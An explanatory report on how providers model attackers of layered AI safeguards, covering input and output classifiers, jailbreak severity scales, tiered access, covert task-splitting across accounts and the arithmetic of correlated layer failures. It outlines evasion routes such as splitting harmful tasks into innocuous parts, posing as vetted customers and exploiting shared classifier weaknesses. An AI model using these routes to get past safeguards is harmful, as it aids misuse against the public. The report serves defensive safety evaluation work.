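# Modelling attackers of layered safeguards on deployed AI systems

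## Layered safeguards and what an attacker model is for

Companies that sell access to AI models want customers to use nearly everything the models can do, except for a small dangerous part, such as help with writing malware or developing a biological weapon. *Safeguards* are the measures a provider uses to keep users from getting that help. They include training the model to refuse, running separate programs that screen its traffic, checking who the customers are, reading logs and closing accounts. None works every time, so providers combine several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Each safeguard in the set is a *layer* that an attacker has to get past. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the usual reason for combining them, which is that each mechanism is imperfect alone but together they make a model "very difficult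 to misuse".

An *attacker model* is a description, usually quantitative, of the people trying to get past a system's safeguards. It starts from assumptions about who they are, what they want and what resources they have, and uses these to estimate how often they get through, what resources that takes and how much harm follows. Providers need one because they mostly can't see real-world harm at the time they have to act. In an afternoon, a tester can count the prompts that get past a screening program, but nobody can count the attackers who gave up.

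### One request through the layers

Suppose someone wants working attack code for a flaw in another company's server software and opens an account with an AI provider to ask for it.

At sign-up the provider has only the details the person gives, such as an email address, a means of payment, and perhaps an employer or an identity document. It can refuse the person or apply stricter or looser rules to the account, but it has no request to judge yet. The details can also be unreliable. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. People also open accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions thousands of fake accounts in campaigns to copy a model's abilities by training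 another model on its answers.

Once the person types the request, an *input classifier* reads it. A classifier is a smaller AI system that sorts text into harmful and harmless, and it can block a request before the main model answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two stages for cybersecurity rather than a single classifier. First, a probe, a lightweight detector that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines that fraction, and the outputs of both stages determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead of the user getting a flat refusal.

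If the classifier lets the request through, the main model receives the whole conversation and may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. A *jailbreak*, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, traditionally targets this layer. A *universal jailbreak* is one that a user can reuse for most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

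An *output classifier* reads what the model writes, so it can block a suspicious answer to a request that looked innocent. But attack code for a paid security test may be identical to attack code for a criminal break-in, and the output never includes the context that distinguishes them. In a post on its cyber classifiers, Anthropic identifies that context as who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

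An automated system or a human analyst reviews the logs afterwards, perhaps days later. Log review covers many conversations at once, so it can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single request, but it can't withdraw an answer the user already has. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose. It has since loosened the rule for some business customers, who are to store the data and, by default, do any human review themselves.

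The last layer is the account ban, which ends the account's access. The person can still open another account, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how hard the first layer makes that. Providers also have milder options. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk and monitors more of their context.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by purpose. Access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the system, system safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

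### Why providers do not simply tighten everything

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it misses. A classifier in effect scores each request, and the provider picks the threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, which takes time to build.

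Because attackers are rare, even a low false positive rate can block far more honest sessions than malicious ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million sessions in a month are malicious, and that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It interrupts about 100,000 honest sessions and catches at most 1,000 malicious ones. Honest users, like attackers, also have to get past every layer, so wrongful blocks accumulate across the layers.

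Anthropic publicly adjusted its position on this trade-off in 2026. It launched Fable 5 with a deliberately wide "safety margin", so the classifiers also blocked requests the company believed were probably benign. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, but professional work in fields such as virology still went to a weaker model.

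Some of the later reduction in interruptions came from a change of policy rather than better detection. Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupts the average Claude Code session about 60% less often for cyber reasons, partly because Anthropic decided to let everyone use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced blocks of all kinds by about a further 55%. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before, but customers cannot check that for themselves as they can the drop in interruptions.

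In cybersecurity, false positives also do some damage to safety, because a flaw that a defender could not get help with stays open to attackers. The people who trigger the classifiers most are often those repairing software, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them face high refusal rates across the leading models.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

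One solution is to give different users different safeguards. A *configuration* specifies which layers are in place and how the provider has set each one, for example a classifier's threshold. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose classifiers block penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, which were in place by October. The 5.2 models have the same split.

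OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers were to get Astra within days of its launch on 3 September, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Wider access for defenders was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme with safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work.

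Tiered access makes false positives less harmful, because the people with the best reason to ask can get access through vetting. It also gives attackers a second route. Someone who wants the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 can try to beat the classifiers on Fable 5.1, or can try to pass as a vetted customer or take over a vetted customer's account. An attacker who gets past the vetting faces fewer layers. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 also accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which makes the identity check more important. An attacker model that covers only the public configuration leaves out this route.

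### Three decisions, and the limits of a success rate

A provider can use an attacker model to help make three decisions. Before launch, it must decide whether to release the AI system, in which configuration and to whom. It must also decide how to divide resources among defences, since engineering time spent on classifiers is unavailable for identity checks or log review. After launch, it must decide when a reported jailbreak or a pattern in the logs is bad enough to justify a patch, a restriction or a withdrawal.

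These discussions most often cite the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that get a harmful answer. It is useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same test, but it is not enough to make any of the three decisions.

Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at the AI Security Institute, showed results from 2024 in *Safeguards in 2025+* (2025) in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Davies described the stakes then as fairly low, because most of what those models could reveal was not very worrying. On OpenAI's tests, Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. Still, a release rule based only on success rates would have wrongly treated the 2024 models as the greater risk.

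Whether raising refusals from 59% to 91.5% was the best use of effort depends on what the other layers were doing. The system gained little if the classifiers already stopped the requests that Sol would otherwise have answered, but a great deal if they missed those requests. The refusal rate doesn't show which was the case, because it measures only one layer.

The June suspension shows the difficulty with intervention. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The attack plainly succeeded as a test result, and the government's reaction took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic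 has an interest in that conclusion, but comparing the result with what attackers could already get is the right test. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding.

After this episode Anthropic and its partners drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. It rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. In one of their examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would rate as severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though it works equally well, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

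### The parts of an attacker model

Modelling starts by describing how many attackers there are, what they want, and what skill, time and money they have. They range from curious amateurs to state programmes. Since real attackers do not report their results, much of the evidence comes from *red teams*, people or programs that attack a system on behalf of a developer or government so that its weaknesses can be measured and fixed. The modeller has to specify which real attackers a red team represents.

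The modeller then lists the layers and estimates how likely each attacker is to get past each one. These estimates cannot be assumed to be independent. An input classifier and the main model read the same text, so one disguise may get a harmful request past both. A single weakness that defeats several layers at once is called a *common-cause failure*, and five layers that share such a weakness may protect little better than one.

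The *evasion cost* is the time or money an attacker spends getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests fulfilled. Anthropic's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale; it does not expect to eliminate them. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. A success rate of zero omits those 74 hours, which are the relevant figure for judging what a better-funded attacker might do.

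Attackers then choose which provider to target, which route to take, how long to persist, and whether to attack at all. The simplest assumption is that they always choose their *best response*, the option with the highest expected payoff given what the defender has done. When the defender commits to a configuration first and the attacker observes it before responding, the situation is a *Stackelberg game*. But people make mistakes, so an alternative rule, *quantal response*, assumes that attackers choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. Its *rationality parameter*, λ, sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At zero the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows towards infinity the rule approaches best response. The choice of rule can change where a defender should spend, because error-prone attackers also use routes that a perfect chooser would ignore.

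An attacker's choices depend on what information they have. Anthropic tells users whenever a classifier has diverted their request to a weaker model. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets an attacker know which attempts failed. Log review gives no such immediate signal, so an attacker may not learn that they have been detected until their account is closed.

The last part is harm. The relevant measure is *uplift*, the increase in expected harm, or in an attacker's chance of success, that access to the model causes. The modeller has to compare an attacker who has this model with one who has only search engines, older models and whatever else is available. Those alternatives keep changing as other models improve, so an estimate of uplift goes out of date even if the provider changes nothing.

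## Specifying the attackers and what counts as success

Nobody can test a claim that a model is safe from misuse until the provider specifies which attackers the claim covers, because safeguards that stop a curious teenager may barely slow down an intelligence service. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that also serve as a sequence of steps, and the first is to state what the safeguards must achieve.

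A developer can usually get this statement by rewriting a line of its usage policy. In the AI Security Institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. This turns an instruction to customers into a claim about the system that a test can show to be false. The Institute describes also naming the threat actors and assumptions in the claim as "valuable", but does not require it.

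In the second step the developer lists its safeguards. It then gathers evidence that they work, from red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks, ideally with outsiders collecting or checking some of it. The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the original claim. That decision is hard to make without specifying the attacker. If a red team fails to break the safeguards, that is evidence about people with roughly the same skills, money and patience, and the developer has to know whether its requirement also covers better-equipped attackers.

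Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) are stricter about the first step in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer, and its requirement describes both the threat actor and the scenario in detail. The scenario narrows a broad category, such as offensive hacking, to a single path to harm, such as writing a computer virus. Experts then write a set of requests that somebody on that path would need answered. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. It covers both state and non-state actors where a scenario involves people.

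### Writing down the novice

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The novice's budget determines what the developer in the example has to buy. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and it also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. The two-week minimum gives the developer some time to notice that a safeguard has failed and repair it. The authors say the developer probably couldn't react in time to harms that someone could cause much faster, and they leave that problem open. Their case also needs a separate claim, backed by expert assessment, that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices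 along this one path. If the model also helps experts, the case fails however well the safeguards do in testing.

A full specification of an attacker covers more than skill, money and time, so the table below has eight entries for each attacker. The novice column follows Clymer and colleagues. The other two columns are illustrative assumptions that a modeller would have to defend or replace.

| | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State |
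|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Large-scale harm by one specified path | Profit, from whichever victims pay | Espionage or sabotage against chosen targets |
| Domain skill | Little or none | Professional | Expert, with specialists for each stage |
| Skill with language models | Not fixed; a skilled red team serves as the upper bound | Moderate, and can buy more | High, with staff to develop new attacks |
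| Money | Under $30,000 | Whatever the expected takings justify | Rarely the limiting factor |
| Time | More than two weeks | Months, while it pays | Years |
| Accounts | Few, and hard to replace after a ban | Many, some of them stolen | Many, some behind front organisations |
| Other tools | Internet, other AI models, black markets | The same, plus its own malware and servers | The same, plus undisclosed software flaws |
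| Aversion to being caught | No separate value; a ban counts as lost time | Accepts lost accounts, fears arrest | Fears exposure of the operation more than arrest |

Differences in budget between these attackers matter less than one might expect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, about 1% of the novice's budget, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A budget limit therefore excludes practically no attackers of the first two models.

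Aversion to being caught is probably the hardest entry to measure. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately from the other safeguards. In the main test, red teamers keep working after they would have lost an account, and the evaluators add a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use. This converts a ban into hours, which seems right for attackers who mind only the delay. But it overstates the risk from timid attackers, who would give up after the first warning for fear of the police. That error is acceptable in a safety case, but a provider deciding how much to spend on warnings and police reports needs to account for it.

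### Two kinds of skill

Domain skill is knowledge of the harmful task, for example how to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Jailbreak skill is the ability to get a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic scores the two separately in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks and notes that a finding can be high on one and low on the other.

People can also be good at one part of an attack and bad at another. A hobbyist who breaks chatbots for fun may be unable to tell a working exploit from a plausible-looking failure, while an experienced penetration tester may never have tried to jailbreak anything. A single "skill" score would put both near the middle, even though the classifiers stop the penetration tester, while the hobbyist gets past them but can't use the answer.

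Domain skill also affects how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Suppose a jailbroken model writes ten exploits, of which two work. An expert can pick out the two. Anthropic scores a jailbreak like this lower on capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

A red team can imitate attackers' jailbreaking skill more easily than their ignorance. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, so that novices are unlikely to do better. The most realistic test would hide the correct answers from the contractors and penalise them for wrong submissions, because a novice who acts on bad information loses time. In the main version of the safety case, contractors instead see a correctness score for each submission and can try again, subject to a rate limit. Real novices get no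 such score, so the test overstates the threat. Clymer and colleagues accept this because they want an upper bound on risk.

Jailbreak skill also spreads faster than domain skill. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everybody who can copy it has that much jailbreak skill until the provider patches it, whereas training in virology doesn't spread that way. A model of attackers should therefore let jailbreak skill jump overnight for all attacker types at once, and let domain skill change slowly.

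### Putting probabilities on the types

A well-resourced attacker doesn't necessarily commit all its resources to one operation. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations. According to Just Security, the hackers' tools were relatively unsophisticated and only a handful of intrusions succeeded. The hackers seem to have gained mostly labour from the model. Providers rarely face the most a state could do, so the modeller should describe what an attacker is likely to commit to one operation.

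A criminal group differs from a state mainly in needing to make a profit. It will move to another provider, or another line of crime, once getting past the safeguards costs more than it expects to earn, whereas a state may continue at a loss.

A provider rarely knows which type of attacker is behind an account, so it has to assign each type a probability. Assigning probabilities to whole types is better than assigning them to each variable separately, because the variables are correlated. Expert attackers also tend to have money and spare accounts, and drawing each value independently would produce unrealistic combinations, such as intelligence services with no money.

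Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a year, and one type of attacker makes a share *w* of them. If that type's chance of success per attempt is *p* with the model and *q* without it, the type produces *Nwp* successes a year, of which *Nw*(*p* − *q*) are due to the model. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice between these two counts can matter.

| Type | Attempts a year | Chance with the model | Chance without it | Expected successes | Successes due to the model |
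|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 950 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Criminal group | 45 | 4% | 3% | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| State | 5 | 40% | 38% | 2.00 | 0.10 |

States make only 0.5% of the attempts but account for 42% of the successes, nearly all of which they would have managed without the model. A provider that counted all successes would therefore prepare mainly for states, even though novices account for 58% of the successes that the model adds and states for about 8%. Weighting successes by harm can change the order again. If one success by a state did ten times the damage of anyone else's, states would again rank first.

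The weights given to each type of attacker will mostly be guesses, because attackers can't easily be surveyed. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling only novices. They use threat experts' judgement to estimate a distribution of how much time a novice will put into an attempt. They also assume a fixed number of attempts a year, so their analysis doesn't account for more people trying when a model becomes easier to misuse. A provider that wants to model several types can at least try several weightings. If the same configuration comes out best whether novices make 80% or 99% of the attempts, the exact figure doesn't matter much.

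### Success as a gain over existing tools

Many published scores measure something simpler than the last column of that table. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

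Neither score shows what an attacker gains from a particular jailbreak, which a provider needs to know when deciding how urgently to fix it. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is an attempt to score that. It is a developer's early draft, published in July 2026 for comment, and it covers only cybersecurity. An assessor scores the technique on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the scanners, exploit frameworks and similar tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak counts as merely informational.
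- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack that the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is scored from the point where the attacker already has the recipe. It is high when a person with little skill at using language models can quickly get from there to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

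The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance when one output is dangerous enough by itself or when no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores is debatable. The expected harm from a jailbreak is closer to their product, because a jailbreak does little damage if nobody can find it or if it gives attackers no added capability. Stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero deals with the second case, but a jailbreak that nobody can find still gets points for gain and breadth.

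The baseline for capability gain is the tools that exist at the time of the assessment, so the Log4Shell jailbreak falls from a severe rating in 2021 to zero today. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a technique can also count as severe without providing new knowledge, if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task takes.

The scale uses one baseline for everybody, which is convenient for triage but too coarse for an attacker model. A state has private tools, so it gains less from the AI model, and a novice may not know how to run public tools. The chance of success without the AI model therefore needs a separate value for each type of attacker.

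The choice of baseline is also contentious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls it an open question on which companies might benefit from a shared approach. One difficulty is that the baseline includes other companies' models. If a rival's model of similar ability can be jailbroken for $300, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-guarded model adds little, so one developer's poor safeguards make other developers' failures look less severe. Another difficulty is that successive releases can each add a small gain over the one before and together add a large one. A fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a given year, would show the total, but it would be a less accurate measure of what an attacker gains from any particular jailbreak today.

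### Criticism and a second version of the scale

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that it developed from that draft.

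The Forum's framework has the same four dimensions under slightly different names, each scored from zero to three. The first two make up severity and the other two likelihood. The capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic scores zero on capability gain if the model's help is no better than the attack services already for sale. A three means the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyber attacks as it would be with no safeguards. Anthropic's top score uses human experts as the reference point instead, so the same jailbreak of a middling model could score higher on the Forum's scale than on Anthropic's. The Forum has asked for comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

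Most of the published criticism responds to Anthropic's first announcement, in June, and some of it applies to both versions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Organisations used those ratings to decide what to repair first, although they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak ratings to have the same problem. Breaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from breaking a model that can act on live infrastructure, even with the same technique, and none of Anthropic's four criteria captures that difference.

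Resilient Cyber also objects to companies maintaining the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP, a software security group, maintain it. Its author helped found a competing OWASP project, but the conflict of interest he points to is real. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint in its title. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to have its own process for receiving jailbreak reports and assessing their severity. An outside assessor would matter most for capability gain, because a company that wants its model back on sale has a reason to find the gain small.

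### Harm spread over many requests

Both scales start from a technique that gets a model to do something it should refuse. Some attackers don't need such a technique because they divide a harmful task into parts that look ordinary, ask about each part separately and combine the answers themselves. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do.

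Brown and colleagues (last revised April 2026) built a benchmark to measure how much attackers gain this way. Their attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. *Misuse uplift* is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone.

This only works with tasks that the weak model can't do and the strong model refuses. Otherwise, either the strong model adds nothing or there is no safeguard to test. The researchers therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that well-guarded models refused and that capable models without such strict safeguards could answer. Of 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

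When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the task across several requests raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, 88.7% with the best jailbreak and 82% with splitting. Splitting a task therefore helps most against the models that refuse most. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts, although it refused nearly all of the questions they came from. Splitting made the results worse on questions that a model would have answered anyway.

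These figures are only an indirect measure of real harm, because the questions are multiple choice and agreement between AI models stands in for a verified answer. GPT-5, the newest model tested, has had several successors, so the percentages will probably date faster than the comparison between methods.

The detection results have the same cause. Brown and colleagues gave a classifier single prompts and measured how often it rated a prompt from a harmful task above one from a permissible task. Guessing would score 0.5. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Some parts of divided tasks probably contain nothing to detect, because an honest user might send exactly the same words.

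The researchers then judged users instead of individual prompts. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history and reads them together. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. Detection got worse again when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history, and the monitor flagged many more innocent users.

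A provider deciding whether to release a model therefore has to define success over the whole task. The attacker succeeds by completing the task, using any combination of answers and tools, and the provider succeeds by identifying the user first. If the provider judges each request separately, a divided task looks like a series of harmless questions that the model answered correctly, and the safeguards get a perfect score.

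Judging a whole history also requires the provider to know who sent each query, and Brown and colleagues assume that it does. But an attacker who splits queries evenly across ten accounts leaves only a tenth of the evidence in each, so the number of accounts may matter more than jailbreak skill in this kind of attack.

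## Calculating the chance of passing several safeguards

Suppose a provider puts three layers of safeguards in front of a model and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of passing all of them is the product of their miss rates, here 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. This is called the product rule.

Most of the quantitative case for stacking safeguards relies on multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

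The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three layers of network defence with illustrative detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of harmless activity. Using three layers instead of one raises the share of attacks detected from 62% to 95%, but it also raises the share of harmless activity flagged by at least one layer from 5% to 14%. These figures also assume that the layers are independent. Layers that make the same mistakes stop fewer attackers than the rule predicts, but their false alarms overlap too, so they interrupt fewer honest users.

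### Miss rates that depend on the earlier layers

A more general formula holds whether or not the layers are independent. The chance of passing three layers is

P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given pass 1) × P(pass 3, given pass 1 and 2).

An attack's chance of passing three layers is the first layer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate among attacks the first missed, times the third's miss rate among attacks both missed. Attacks that pass one layer are probably better disguised, so the next layer may miss more of them. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks when tested alone, but the second misses half of those that pass the first, and the third misses 80% of those that pass both. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4% of attacks get through, forty times the 0.1% that the product rule gives by multiplying the three standalone rates.

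To estimate these factors, a tester has to run the same attacks through every layer and record whether each layer blocks each attack, even if an earlier layer would have stopped it. Separate reports on each layer that use different attacks don't contain this information. The test also has to be large. If the layers were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would pass all three. A tester who tries 3,000 attacks and sees none get through can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

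A safeguard's miss rate also depends on the kind of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models. One of them, a filter that looks for improbable strings of text, blocked every prompt that carried a machine-generated suffix of odd characters, but none of the hundred prompts that another program had assembled from fluent sentences. Multiplying one safeguard's miss rate on the first kind of attack by another's miss rate on the second would therefore not give any attacker's chance of passing both.

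The estimate for human reviewers in *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, shows how easy it is to overlook conditional rates. For an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Patil estimates the chances of passing four of the layers as 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, and multiplies them to get 0.045%. The 5% is for the reviewers, on the grounds that they catch most flagged cases. But conversations reach a reviewer mainly when an automatic layer flags them. An attack that gets past all three automatic layers will usually not reach a reviewer, so the reviewers' miss rate on those attacks is probably much nearer 100% than 5%. Leaving the reviewers out gives 0.9%, twenty times higher.

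The product rule applies only when any single layer can stop an attack, so it also fails when a reviewer can dismiss another layer's alert and let the attack through. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a human analyst wrongly dismisses a tenth of genuine alerts. Raising the share of alerts that the analyst reviews from 12% to 100% cuts false alarms from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 97% to 89%.

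### Why layers fail together

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed safety architecture for AI providers, lists four things that make layers fail together: shared training data, base models, policy taxonomies and infrastructure.

If a provider trains two classifiers on the same collection of known jailbreaks, a disguise missing from the collection is new to both. Two classifiers built from the same base model may misread the same rare language. When every layer uses the same policy taxonomy, which is the list of what counts as harmful, a dangerous request missing from the list passes them all. The divided tasks that Brown and colleagues tested may get past any number of text-reading layers for a similar reason. If layers share infrastructure, one outage or faulty update can switch off several at once.

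Alotaibi and Ahmed add that many safeguards are built around the same main model. Probes depend on its activations, and some filters depend on its estimate of how likely each word is. An input that moves the model away from its trained refusals may also cause errors in these probes and filters.

Knight and Leveson studied this problem in software long before language models. They tested the idea that several teams could write the same program independently and let the versions check each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes a newer experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which twelve AI models wrote the programs. Combining five programs by majority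 vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

Layers can fail together even when they share nothing, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each of three layers misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55% of hard ones, so that each layer's overall miss rate is 10%. If the layers err independently on any given attack, 0.0125% of ordinary attacks and 16.6% of hard ones get past all three. That is about 1.7% of all attacks, seventeen times the 0.1% that the product rule gives. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard and sends only those gets through 16.6% of the time.

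### A common cause sets a floor

The simplest way to put shared weaknesses into the calculation is to suppose that a common cause defeats all the layers at once with probability γ (gamma), and that the layers fail independently the rest of the time. The chance of passing them all is then

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the miss rates).

With γ = 2% and three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the chance of passing all three is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. A fourth layer of the same quality lowers it only to 2.01%, and a hundred more couldn't bring it below 2%. Halving γ while keeping three layers would lower it to 1.1%.

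The 10% here is each layer's miss rate when the common cause is absent. A tester who measured a layer in ordinary use would count both kinds of failure and find a miss rate of 11.8%. If 10% were the measured rate, the chance of passing every layer would be 2.05%. The difference is small in this example, but it grows when γ is a large part of the measured rate.

Eslamimehr proves that the formula is an upper bound if the common cause occurs with probability at most γ and the layers otherwise fail independently, each at no more than its stated rate. To certify a joint miss rate below some target from these assumptions, a provider must first get γ below that target. If γ is 2% and the target is 0.1%, better classifiers won't help, and the provider has to make its layers less alike. The true rate may be lower than the bound, because a common weakness may not defeat every layer every time. The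 proof doesn't determine γ, which Eslamimehr treats as something to estimate from red-team exercises.

Eslamimehr gives a weaker bound that requires no assumption about dependence between the layers. The share of attacks that every layer misses can't exceed the share that the best layer misses alone, which is 10% in the example.

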